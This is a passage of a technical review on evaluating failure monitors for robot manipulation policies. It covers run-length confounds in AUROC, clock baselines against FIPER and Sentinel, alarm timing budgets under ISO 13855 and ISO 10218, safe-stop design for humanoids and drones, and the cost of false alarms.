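Before the audit, Gu and colleagues had already pointed out in *SAFE* (2025) that a detector that only counts elapsed time would be perfect on the LIBERO simulator. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured the effect on their own simulated runs, in which every failure lasted until the time limit. A count of action-chunk boundaries reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all 18 validation splits and on all three sets of held-out tasks. They also tested a progress monitor that measures how long the robot's hand has gone without moving more than a centimetre between chunks. Its AUROC was 0.979 over whole runs but 0.637 over the early steps alone.

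In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in four other scores. On a simulated tabletop benchmark, successful runs took a median of 13 policy queries and failed runs took 28. The team computed AUROC over whole runs and then over the first five queries, which every run reached.

| Score | Whole run | First five queries |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between actions for reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 |
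| Disagreement between actions for altered camera images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Disagreement after small changes to the policy's activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Change of plan between successive chunks | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Only 14 of the 500 runs failed, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, and all four are consistent with guessing. Adding an extra mug to the scene produced 51 failures, which gave a better estimate. In those runs, the number of queries alone scored 0.999, while the best of the four scores reached 0.600 over the first five queries.

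### The most that run length can earn

Li and colleagues derive a ceiling on the balanced accuracy that run length alone can produce. Let $F_S(\tau)$ be the share of successful runs that last at most $\tau$ steps, and $F_F(\tau)$ the same share for failed runs. A clock set to $\tau$ raises an alarm in exactly the runs that last longer than $\tau$. It therefore catches a share $1 - F_F(\tau)$ of failures and leaves a share $F_S(\tau)$ of successes alone, so

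$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{[1 - F_F(\tau)] + F_S(\tau)}{2} = \frac{1 + [F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)]}{2} \leq \frac{1 + D}{2}$$

where $D$ is the largest value of $F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)$ at any step. If successes and failures have the same lengths, $D$ is 0 and the ceiling is 0.5. If every success ends before the shortest failure does, $D$ is 1 and a clock can be perfect.

In the simulated task of sorting two blocks into boxes, about 52% of failed runs lasted to the time limit, and no successful run did. A timer set to raise an alarm at the last step would catch those failures without a false alarm, giving a balanced accuracy of (0.52 + 1) / 2 = 0.76. No other alarm time does better on this task.

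The calculation needs only run lengths and outcomes, so engineers can do it before they build a monitor. Li and colleagues applied it to 25 sets of runs released with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE. The ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, most successful runs also continued to the time limit, and the ceiling was between 0.50 and 0.62. The 25 sets are not independent, because 13 of them cover one simulated task under different settings, and the FIPER and Sentinel chair-pushing sets may contain the same runs.

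When the ceiling is high, a balanced accuracy below it is weak evidence that a monitor detects anything besides run length, though a high ceiling doesn't prove that the monitor relies on run length. A better policy can make the problem worse, because the ceiling stays the same or rises if successes become quicker while failures still last until the time limit.

### The clock against published monitors

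The ceiling is a somewhat unfair comparison because it uses the best alarm time for the test runs, which nobody knows in advance. Li and colleagues therefore also tested the clock with each monitor's own procedure, using the same calibration runs, threshold types and scoring. They began with FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the planned actions are scattered. They ran its official code on the released runs and got within 0.05 of the published results on all five tasks.

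| Task | Length-only ceiling | Clock, balanced accuracy | FIPER, balanced accuracy | Clock, TWA | FIPER, TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.76 | 0.726 | 0.661 | 0.511 | 0.542 |
| Placing a block | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) | 1.00 | 0.971 | 0.712 | 0.525 | 0.554 |
| Folding a rope | 0.90 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.498 | 0.676 |
| Pushing a chair | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.833 | 0.836 |

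The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was on PushT, where every failed run lasted the full 38 steps. Both methods caught nearly every failure there, but FIPER raised false alarms in 56% of successful runs and the clock in 6%.

Even so, FIPER often raises correct alarms before a run has gone on unusually long. Li and colleagues checked how many of its correct alarms came after the step by which 95% of the successful calibration runs had ended. The share was 21% on PushT, 3% on block placing and 70% on chair pushing, though chair pushing had only ten failures.

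The clock did poorly on block placing mostly because its threshold was so high that it never raised an alarm. A threshold set at the length that 95% of calibration successes stayed within would have caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3.5% of successes. A poor result from the clock therefore doesn't rule out that a score reflects elapsed time, and the ceiling is worth reporting as well.

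The clock did much worse against FIPER on TWA, which gives late alarms less credit. Its TWA was never significantly higher than FIPER's, and it was clearly lower on block placing and rope folding. But a clock can still get a high TWA when successful runs end early. If every success ends by step 16 of 48, a clock that raises its alarm right afterwards gets two thirds of the credit for each failure, and its TWA is 0.83. If successes take up to 40 steps, its TWA is only 0.58. A clock tuned on the test runs could also have beaten FIPER's TWA on two tasks, reaching 0.646 on block placing and 0.570 on PushT.

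The results for Sentinel were similar. In ten versions of its simulated PushT test, the clock's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 and STAC's from 0.57 to 1.00. On the real chair-pushing runs, the comparison also depended on how often each program could raise an alarm. GPT-4o had a TWA of 0.745 and the clock had 0.757, but the clock's TWA fell to 0.643 when it could raise an alarm only at the two moments per run when GPT-4o gave a verdict.

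### Changing only the stopping rule

To isolate the cause, Li and colleagues fixed their main comparison in advance, then recorded 816 new simulated runs of the policy GR00T on four tasks. Each run continued to the time limit even if the robot had already succeeded. On these full-length runs, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500. When the team cut the same recordings at the moment of success, it rose to 0.965. The clock then caught every failure and raised false alarms in 7% of successes.

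The paper describes this result as "nearly fixed by construction", since every failed run reached the time limit and the threshold came from the lengths of successful runs. The new information is that the successful runs ended well before the limit. The result is still a clear demonstration because the robot behaved identically in both cases.

The same recordings show how the usual evaluation can undervalue a useful score. The team computed how far each camera image was from images of successful runs. Over whole runs that stopped at success, this score had an AUROC of 0.905, below the clock's 1.000. Among runs still going a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to the limit, the image score reached 0.73, 0.76 and 0.68, while the clock was no better than guessing. The camera images therefore did contain evidence of failure.

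### Cutting every run to the shortest

One remedy is to cut every run to the length of the shortest one. In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues did this separately for each LIBERO-10 task, so every run of a task had the same number of chances to produce a high score. Li and colleagues found that this cut lowered the AUROC of one of the simple scores released with SAFE, based on the probabilities of the policy's outputs, from 0.88 to 0.63.

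However, the test no longer covers the later part of the task. If the quickest successful delivery of the glass takes four seconds, the test leaves out a slide that starts at five. A monitor that detects every slide would then look no better than guessing. On four of FIPER's five tasks, the shortest run lasts only 16–24% of the time limit.

Cutting each task's runs at a different step also leaves differences between tasks. Suppose the cut comes at step 20 in an easy task, where 10 of 100 runs fail, and at step 60 in a hard one, where 50 of 100 fail. The clock gives every run of the hard task a higher score, so the clock's AUROC is 0.74 over all 200 runs, even though it is 0.5 within each task. In SAFE's LIBERO-10 data, the clock's AUROC over all tasks was still 0.587 after the cut. A score based only on each task's failure rate in other runs reached 0.843. Computing AUROC within each task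 and averaging the results solves this problem, as does testing equal numbers of failures and successes per task.

Researchers can also give every run the same length by letting the robot continue after it succeeds. Gu and colleagues did this in SimplerEnv and on their real arm, so differences in run length can't explain SAFE's results there. But a monitor can then score well by detecting that the task is finished. In two successful runs on the real arm, SAFE's score stopped rising once the task was complete. This helps distinguish successful runs from failed ones afterwards, but it doesn't help warn of a failure.

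### Comparing only the runs still going

A method from medical statistics lets the evaluator include later steps in the test. The evaluator chooses a step, removes every run that has ended by then, and checks how well the alarms or scores up to that step separate the remaining failures from the remaining successes. All the remaining runs have lasted equally long at that step, so a monitor that uses only elapsed time gets a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5.

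Li and colleagues applied this to FIPER at a quarter of the longest run's length, and required at least five successes and five failures among the remaining runs. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 on sorting and 0.601 on block placing, both better than guessing. On PushT it was 0.533, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. It was 0.669 on rope folding, but with only 20 runs the 95% interval ran from 0.49 to 0.84. Chair pushing had only four successes left, so it fell short of the minimum.

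The choice of evaluation method can affect which monitor looks best. On the sorting task, five detectors and the clock were ranked by balanced accuracy, first over whole runs and then a quarter of the way in. Six scores form 15 pairs, and 14 changed order between the two rankings, so Kendall's rank correlation (the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by all pairs) was (1 − 14) / 15 = −0.87.

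This reversal is uncertain. Without the clock, the correlation was −0.80, with a 95% interval from −1.00 to 0.20, so the order of the five detectors alone may not have reversed. On block placing, the two rankings agreed somewhat (0.33). The analysis was also exploratory, since the team planned it after seeing earlier results. The result is a good reason not to choose a monitor by whole-run accuracy alone, but it doesn't show which monitor to choose.

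The main weakness of this approach is that the remaining runs are an unusual sample. If the arm normally delivers the glass in ten seconds, the successes still going at twelve are mostly runs in which it fumbled or tried again, and results for those runs may not apply to ordinary ones. The sample also shrinks at each later step. In the test with the extra mug, Li, Tan and colleagues had only 85–175 of their 500 runs left at the later steps. Two of their scores reached 0.70–0.79 around the twelfth query, but they note that an alarm that late leaves very little time to intervene. At the first seven queries, only disagreement between reworded instructions was better than guessing, at about 0.60.

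It isn't clear that this approach leads to better choices of detector than cutting every run to the length of the shortest. Li and colleagues (*EgoOddball*) tried both on the sorting task, choosing a detector on half of the runs and testing it on the other half. Choosing by accuracy among the runs still going at the quarter mark gave a result 0.045 higher than choosing by whole-run accuracy. Cutting runs to the shortest led to the same choices and the same gain.

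### Choosing settings on separate runs

A score can also be too high because the evaluators chose the monitor's settings using the test runs. Suppose each of ten settings raises an alarm at random in half of the runs. On a test with ten failures and ten successes, the best of the ten will have a balanced accuracy of about 0.67 on average. On new runs, that setting will average 0.50.

FIPER's settings were chosen using its test results. To estimate how much this affected its scores, Li and colleagues split the runs into two halves, chose the settings on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. FIPER's TWA fell by 0.040 on average and by 0.153 on rope folding, while its balanced accuracy barely changed (−0.003). The rope-folding estimate is rough because each half has only about ten runs. Both halves come from the same policy and recording sessions,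 so this check doesn't measure how well the settings would suit a new robot.

Gu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing SAFE's settings on runs of familiar tasks and then testing it on unseen tasks. Their results for familiar tasks may still be somewhat too high.

### What a monitor adds to a timer

Elapsed time is legitimate evidence because it is available to the robot during the run. If the arm normally delivers the glass in ten seconds and is still moving after twenty, something has probably gone wrong, and a timer is a simple, reliable way to detect that. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the cost of acting on alarms, stopping every run at step 168 cost less than using the progress monitor. A monitor with a camera and a neural network should therefore have to outperform a timer, especially in the seconds before the timer would raise an alarm.

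Some scores contain information that elapsed time does not. Li and colleagues cut the 20 chair-pushing runs to the length of the shortest, so that elapsed time could not distinguish failures from successes, and scored each run by how far its images were from images of successful runs. The AUROC was 0.94, but it fell to 0.47 after heavy blurring, even though the blurred images were farther from those of successful runs. However, a score that rose only with image brightness would have reached 0.78, so part of the 0.94 may reflect the lighting or the camera view.

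The audit doesn't show how good SAFE's trained detectors are, because Li and colleagues tested only simple scores from the SAFE release that need no training. Gu and colleagues had already cut their LIBERO-10 runs to the length of the shortest one, so the audit gives little reason to doubt SAFE's published AUROCs.

Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much a camera adds to what a monitor can learn from the robot's movements. They trained one classifier on the elapsed time, the arm's position and its past actions. A second classifier also received the distance between the current image and images of successful runs. They then froze both classifiers, recorded new GR00T runs and applied the classifiers a quarter of the way through each run.

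The first attempt, with 416 runs of four tasks, produced no valid result because one task had only four successes among the runs still going, and the plan required at least five per task. For the second attempt, the team recorded 1,248 runs of two tasks, putting a carrot on a plate and a spoon on a towel. The AUROC was 0.7717 without the image score and 0.7752 with it. The gain of 0.0035 had a 95% interval from 0.0007 to 0.0062, so it was probably real, but it was far below 0.02, which the team had set in advance as the smallest useful improvement. With the image score, the classifier ordered three or four more of every 1,000 failure–success pairs correctly. The image score lowered the AUROC slightly for the carrot task (−0.001) and raised it for the spoon task (+0.008).

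The test measures only part of what vision contributes, because the policy chooses its actions from camera images and a classifier that receives those actions already has some visual information. A single number for unfamiliarity is also a crude summary of an image, and a monitor that tracked whether the spoon was slipping might gain much more from the camera. The test covered one policy and 24 starting arrangements per task. It measured only whether the run would eventually succeed, so even a larger gain would not have shown that the camera gave an earlier warning.

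## Checking that an alarm leaves time to stop

Whether an alarm comes in time depends on the delays between the first sign of trouble and the robot reaching a safe state. Engineers can measure most of these delays before deployment.

### The chain of delays

A camera or other sensor first has to record the evidence. The monitor then has to reach its next query, process the data and deliver the alarm. A controller or a person decides what to do, and the robot needs time to brake. The response prevents harm only if

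$$t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{deliver}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{evidence}}$$

The wait for the next query can last as long as the interval between two queries, so a safety calculation should use the whole interval. A monitor that accumulates evidence, such as the barrier-certificate monitor, may need many queries before it raises an alarm.

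Suppose the glass-carrying arm moves at 0.5 m/s. Its monitor runs once a second and takes 0.2 seconds to compute a score, and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop. If other delays are negligible, the arm can travel up to 0.5 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.75 m after the evidence appears. The computing time is realistic, since Ajith and colleagues measured 0.18–0.20 seconds per query for RoboMonitor on a single graphics processor.

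The table varies the query interval and the speed. It assumes the arm brakes equally hard at every speed, so stopping takes 0.15 seconds from 0.25 m/s and 0.6 seconds from 1 m/s. It also assumes the arm moves at full speed until it stops, which slightly overstates the distance.

| Query interval | 0.25 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.34 m | 0.75 m | 1.80 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.21 m | 0.50 m | 1.30 m |
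| 0.2 s | 0.14 m | 0.35 m | 1.00 m |

Doubling the speed more than doubles the distance the arm travels before it stops, because braking takes longer too. Querying the monitor more often shortens this distance, but at 0.5 m/s the arm would still travel 0.25 m during computation and braking, even with no wait for the next query.

When the glass slips, the time matters more than the distance. The slide starts at 5.0 seconds, and the arm has to start lowering the glass by 5.8 seconds. With one query a second, the arm starts lowering it between 5.2 and 6.2 seconds. If the slide is equally likely to begin at any point between two queries, the arm responds in time in 60% of runs. With a query every half second, the arm always responds by 5.7 seconds. Both results assume that the monitor recognises the slide in the first image that shows it, which is optimistic.

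The robot's software can add further delay. *RoboMATCH* (2026) describes a controller with two modes. In one, the controller checks for anomalies before every step and, if it finds one, cuts the batch of actions short. In the other, used for fine movements, the monitor can't interrupt a short batch, although low-level safety checks still run.

Timing the whole chain on the real robot is therefore worthwhile. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing the robot's permission to move at random points in a task, comparing its actions with the approved plan, and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator.

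### Time budgets in safety standards

Machine safety engineers already convert delays into distances. ISO 13855 covers the placement of light curtains, pressure mats and similar safeguards. In it, ISO (2024) defines the overall response time $T$ as the time from the activation of the sensor to the intended reduction in risk. The current formula for the distance between safeguard and hazard, as given in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, is

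$$S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z$$

$K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 m/s for walking or 2 m/s for a reaching arm. $D_{DS}$ allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it responds, and $Z$ covers factors such as measurement error and fading brakes. Engineers who measure $T$ must use the highest of ten measurements. The 2024 edition also has a formula for hazards that move towards the person.

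*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the delays for a small humanoid that works behind a light curtain.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Safety controller's input | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller's cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless transmission | 30–39 ms; time-out at up to 192 ms |
| Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms |
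| Robot comes to a stop | 300–1,000 ms |

The team's worst case of about 1.1 seconds matches the total with the usual wireless delay, but with the time-out limit the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. When they cut the connection in 12 trials, the robot took 0.5–1.3 seconds to stop. At walking speed, the difference adds about 25 cm to the required distance, raising it from 1.8 to 2.0 m before any supplements. The robot's workspace measures only 3 m by 1.5 m. Faster electronics would barely help, because the robot's own stopping motion takes up most of the time.

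A fixed distance is inconvenient when people and robots share a space, so speed and separation monitoring changes the robot's speed as people move. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a set-up in which a laser scanner monitors two zones. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when the person enters the inner one.

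The rules for this method are now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations. The latest edition (ISO, 2025) incorporates most of an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, and includes a mandatory annex on separation distance. The standard is for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it doesn't cover home robots.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the classical speed limit. For a person at distance $d$ who approaches at speed $v_h$, it is

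$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a T_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - a T_r - v_h$$

where $a$ is the robot's braking deceleration, $T_r$ its reaction time before braking, and $C$ a safety margin. They use 1.6 m/s for the person, 2.5 m/s² for braking, 0.15 seconds for the reaction and 0.25 m for the margin. With these values, the robot may move at 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away, but has to be almost still at 0.5 m.

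The same formula shows why a slow failure monitor is a poor substitute for a safety scanner. With a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, the arm may move at 0.5 m/s once the person is at least 0.94 m away. If the arm relied on the once-a-second monitor, its reaction time would be 1.2 seconds, and the person would have to be at least 3.1 m away.

The required separation also depends on how fast a person is assumed to approach. For a small shared workspace, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s, which gives a separation of roughly 35 cm. At 1.6 m/s, it would be about 53 cm.

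Cautious limits can greatly slow a robot's work. In a 15,000-second simulation, Parma and colleagues' standard controller ran at an average of 15% of normal speed and completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. A controller that could steer around the person completed 994 laps, but it strayed from its planned path, which could cause other collisions. The slowdown depends heavily on the layout and on how often people come near. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a stop zone recalculated every 0.1 seconds added only 11% to production time.

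These distances protect people who approach a machine, but they don't cover every way a robot might harm someone already beside it. ISO 13855 excludes ejected materials, gravity falls, and people who run, jump or fall. If a robot might drop a glass on someone's foot, engineers have to work out the time budget from the physics of the task.

Road-vehicle engineers start from a time limit. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval.

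If we apply this interval loosely to the glass, it runs from the bad grip at 2.0 seconds to the impact at 6.9, a total of 4.9 seconds. But a camera-based monitor may not detect a problem until the glass slides at 5.0 seconds, only 1.9 seconds before impact. A sensor that detected the bad grip directly could gain more time than any improvement in computing speed.

### When a person has to respond

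A person can add more delay than the rest of the chain combined. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. People tend to respond faster in an emergency. In the glass example, though, even if the monitor runs at the moment the slide begins, its alarm arrives at 5.2 seconds, which leaves the operator 0.6 seconds to notice it, understand it and start lowering the glass.

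Frequent false alarms make a response less likely. In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) varied the share of alarms that were true, and about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to that share. In the earlier example with a 2% failure rate, 27% of the monitor's alarms were true. A robot operator who behaved like these participants would act on about one alarm in four. Since the operator can't tell which alarms are true, about three quarters of the detected failures would get no response. Operators of real robots may behave differently, especially if they can check an alarm quickly on a screen.

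For fast hazards, the robot therefore has to make the first response itself. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out four responses for a robot with no acceptable action left: stop, back up to an earlier position, look for a new plan, and, only if those fail, ask a person to take over. The paper also recommends that developers report both the collision rate and how often the robot uses these fallbacks, because a robot that avoids collisions by stopping constantly isn't useful.

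That list starts with a stop that engineers have checked in advance for every state the robot may be in, but for some robots no such stop exists.

### When stopping causes harm

A robot that is holding something can make matters worse by stopping. If a glass is already sliding, stopping the arm won't keep it from falling. Gao and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a robot can put down a mug only if there is a suitable surface and a clear path to it. The robot then has to check that the area is clear and the mug is stable before it moves again.

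A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, so its safe state may be a stop at the roadside. Getting there takes longer than braking in the lane, and the car needs working steering and some view of the road throughout.

A humanoid needs its motors and balance controller to stay upright, so cutting the power or stopping too abruptly can make it fall. Ding and colleagues point out that if a stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down first. Its stopping time therefore depends on where it is in its stride, and the safety calculation has to use the longest stopping time.

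Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, tested when a humanoid could stop safely while picking up an object from a conveyor, carrying it and putting it down. In simulation, they triggered a prepared stop at many moments in the task and recorded whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. At moments spread evenly through the task, the stop failed about 29% of the time.

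That high rate reflects the chosen stop as much as it reflects humanoids. In most failures, the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something while moving to the final posture. The program that carried out the stop had no information about nearby objects. A stop that first moved the robot away from the conveyor might fail much less often.

Sun and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the stop would work if triggered in the robot's current state. On five new runs recorded with the real robot, it identified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones, though the safe and unsafe labels still came from simulation. In a separate simulated test, increasing the floor's friction reduced the share of unsafe states it identified from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot was more likely to trip. Sun and colleagues suggest triggering the stop before the robot enters a state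 from which it can't stop safely. With this stop, however, the robot would often have to halt before picking up or putting down the object, because most of the risk is in those phases.

Once a fall is unavoidable, a warning can only help reduce the harm. Under the strongest pushes tested in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a monitor predicted falls with high confidence an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. The paper describes this as potentially enough time to start a response that limits the harm. But many warnings may be shorter than the average, and anyone relying on it also needs to know how long the response takes.

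### Keeping a safe manoeuvre available

One solution is to make sure a safe manoeuvre exists before anything goes wrong. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) developed this approach in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* for robots that may suddenly lose reliable camera-based perception. Their example is a delivery drone that lands when its vision fails. Landing at once could put it in a tree or on a road, so the drone must plan its route with a possible landing in mind. They criticise earlier systems for assuming that a fallback, such as handing control to a person, is always safe.

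Their method begins with a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without the failed perception system. A drone standing on clear ground with its motors off is in such a state. Formally, a set $X_R$ of safe states is a recovery set if a recovery policy $\pi_R$ keeps the robot inside it whatever disturbance $w$ occurs:

$$f(x, \pi_R(y), w) \in X_R \quad \text{for every } x \in X_R \text{ and } w \in W$$

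Here $f$ gives the next state, $W$ is the set of disturbances the engineers allow for, and $y$ is the information that remains reliable, such as a motion sensor's readings.

While the robot works normally, its controller repeatedly plans both how to continue the task and how to reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps using only $y$. It changes the task plan only as much as needed to keep the recovery plan feasible, so the robot already has a fallback it can carry out if an alarm comes.

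The guarantee depends on a good model of the robot's motion, known limits on disturbances, and some measurements that stay accurate. The alarm must also go off when perception errors exceed the limit the controller was designed for. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm's threshold with a form of conformal prediction, using trial runs that include such errors.

The 2023 method did not allow for a monitor that is slow to reach a decision. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) adds this allowance in a system called AESOP. A fast detector compares what the robot sees with its past experience. If something looks unusual, a large language model decides whether it is dangerous and which fallback to use. Until the answer arrives, the robot follows a path shared by all the available fallbacks, so each one remains possible.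 It usually slows down while it waits.

A test of AESOP on a simulated drone allowed the language model up to 1.5 seconds to answer. Across 500 scenarios, the drone reached the landing area the model chose 100% of the time with AESOP, 23% with the 2023 method, and 15% with a planner that looked for an escape only after detecting danger.

The 100% follows largely from the design, since the planner guarantees that the chosen landing area stays within reach if the model answers in time. The figure doesn't show that the model chose well. In a separate test on written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones.

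The time limit also has to be realistic. When the team timed GPT-4 over a network for their real drone, it took 18.9 seconds on average to respond. At the simulated drone's average speed of 2.5 m/s, a drone would travel 47 m in that time, compared with less than 4 m in 1.5 seconds. Newer models may be faster, but the plan has to allow for the slowest answer the robot might wait for.

For the water-carrying arm, a simple version would be to carry the glass low along a table instead of across open floor, so that a surface is always within reach. That route may be slower, and engineers would still have to test how long the arm takes to set the glass down from each point. A formal guarantee would be harder to get than for a drone, because the controller would need a reliable model of how a wet glass slips in a gripper.

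## Testing whether acting on alarms improves outcomes

A stop can itself cause harm, so even an alarm that comes in time can leave the robot worse off. Any response to a false alarm delays a delivery that would have succeeded. Whether a monitor is useful or a nuisance therefore depends on the response its alarms trigger.

To measure how much acting on an alarm helps, researchers need to find out what would have happened without the response. They can't observe both outcomes on a real robot, but in a simulator they can return to the same moment and try each option.

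### Replaying a run from a saved moment

RESCUE, the framework from Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, compares continuing with intervening for two vision-language-action models (VLAs), OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks. From each saved moment, the robot either carries on or follows a scripted recovery, in which it releases anything it is gripping and backs away before the policy resumes. The recovery takes 20 or 30 of the run's 220 steps. Small random changes to the arm's commands make repeated attempts differ. The study used 128,340 of these restarts, or branches.

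The share of branches that succeed gives an estimate of $Q(t,a)$, the chance that response $a$ at step $t$ still completes the task before the original time limit. If $A$ is the set of available responses and $\tau$ the required chance of success, the recoverability horizon is

$$H = \max\left\{t : \max_{a \in A} Q(t,a) \geq \tau\right\}$$

The main results use $\tau = 0.5$. Each moment gets four branches at first, and 16 if the result is close. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so a moment counts as recoverable only if at least three of four branches succeed, or at least ten of 16.

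The table shows how many failed runs had at least one recoverable moment.

| Policy and conditions | Failed runs | Carrying on | Scripted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noisy commands | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noisier commands | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, the number rises to 34 if the robot can use whichever response works better. The script also gave the robot more time, with a horizon typically 40 steps later in the 13 failures that had a horizon under both responses. But with noisy commands the script made things worse, perhaps because it used up time and let go of objects that the policy was still holding properly.

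Even the 14 runs that the policy could rescue by carrying on depend on the random changes. When the team removed those changes, OpenVLA-OFT repeated its original failure in all 61 checkable runs, though 31 still had a moment from which the script could recover. The time limit also matters, since giving π0.5 a fresh time allowance after the restart, instead of the time left from the original run, changed the verdict for 29 of its 55 failures.

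A robot can also become recoverable again after its situation worsens. In 8 of 20 failures the team studied with more branches, the script's chance of success did not simply decline over time. PREFAIL's halving search could miss the true horizon in such runs.

In the failures where both the alarm and the horizon for carrying on could be measured, every monitor in the study raised most of its alarms after the horizon. The horizon often falls early in the run, so even an alarm at a random moment came too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures. This may partly explain why the monitors' alarms were late.

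### How many false alarms a reset can pay for

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, reset the scene and start again. This can't rescue the current attempt, but it saves the time the robot would have spent finishing an attempt that was going to fail. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many false alarms a monitor can raise before they waste more time than stopping early saves.

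They assign a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful run, so each step carries a penalty $c$ of about 0.001. Suppose a share $p$ of attempts fail after $T_f$ steps, and the monitor catches a share $d$ of those failures at step $t_d$ on average. The robot needs a reset whether or not the monitor catches the failure, so each catch avoids only the penalty for the remaining steps, $c(T_f - t_d)$.

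A false alarm at step $t_{\text{fa}}$ interrupts a run that would have succeeded at step $T_s$. The robot saves the rest of that run but has to pay for a reset and then complete the task from the start, which costs $C$ on average without a monitor. The net cost of a false alarm is

$$K = 1 - c(T_s - t_{\text{fa}}) + C$$

With a false-alarm rate $f$, the monitor breaks even when $p\,d\,c(T_f - t_d) = (1-p)\,f\,K$. Solving for $f$ gives the break-even rate:

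$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{K}$$

All of these numbers except the penalty for a reset come from ordinary logs. The team applied the formula to their progress monitor, which measures how long the robot's hand has gone without moving much.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail, $p$ | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Failures caught, $d$ | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Length of a failed run, $T_f$ | 220 steps | 220 steps |
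| Average alarm in a failed run, $t_d$ | Step 133.0 | Step 129.3 |
| Average false alarm, $t_{\text{fa}}$ | Step 61.9 | Step 62.7 |
| Natural length of the runs with false alarms, $T_s$ | 116.0 steps | 128.9 steps |
| Median successful run, which sets $c$ | 97 steps | 112 steps |
| Cost of completing a task without a monitor, $C$ | 0.297 | 0.255 |
| **Affordable false-alarm rate, $f^*$** | **1.01%** | **0.45%** |
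| **Actual false-alarm rate** | **7.25%** | **7.04%** |

In 1,000 attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, 137 fail, and the monitor catches about 121 of those failures. Each catch saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, for a total of about 11 resets. Each false alarm adds the equivalent of 1.24 resets, so about nine false alarms cancel the saving, and the monitor raises about 63. Overall, acting on the alarms added the equivalent of 0.0835 resets per completed task (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139).

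The threshold was meant to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, a common target. Even if it had, there would have been five times as many false alarms as the robot could tolerate.

Better detection would help only a little. A detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save all 220 steps, worth only 0.23 of a reset. False alarms would cancel that benefit if their rate exceeded 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT or 2.0–2.4% with π0.5, depending on when they came. Giving time more weight doesn't change the conclusion. When a typical successful run counts as half a reset instead of a tenth, the progress monitor still adds 0.055 resets per task.

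Alarms are more useful when a robot fails often. In six tests that weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its commands, a monitor modelled on SAFE improved outcomes in three. The largest improvement was a reduction of 0.043 resets per completed task, with a policy that failed in 34% of attempts.

### Good scores and poor decisions

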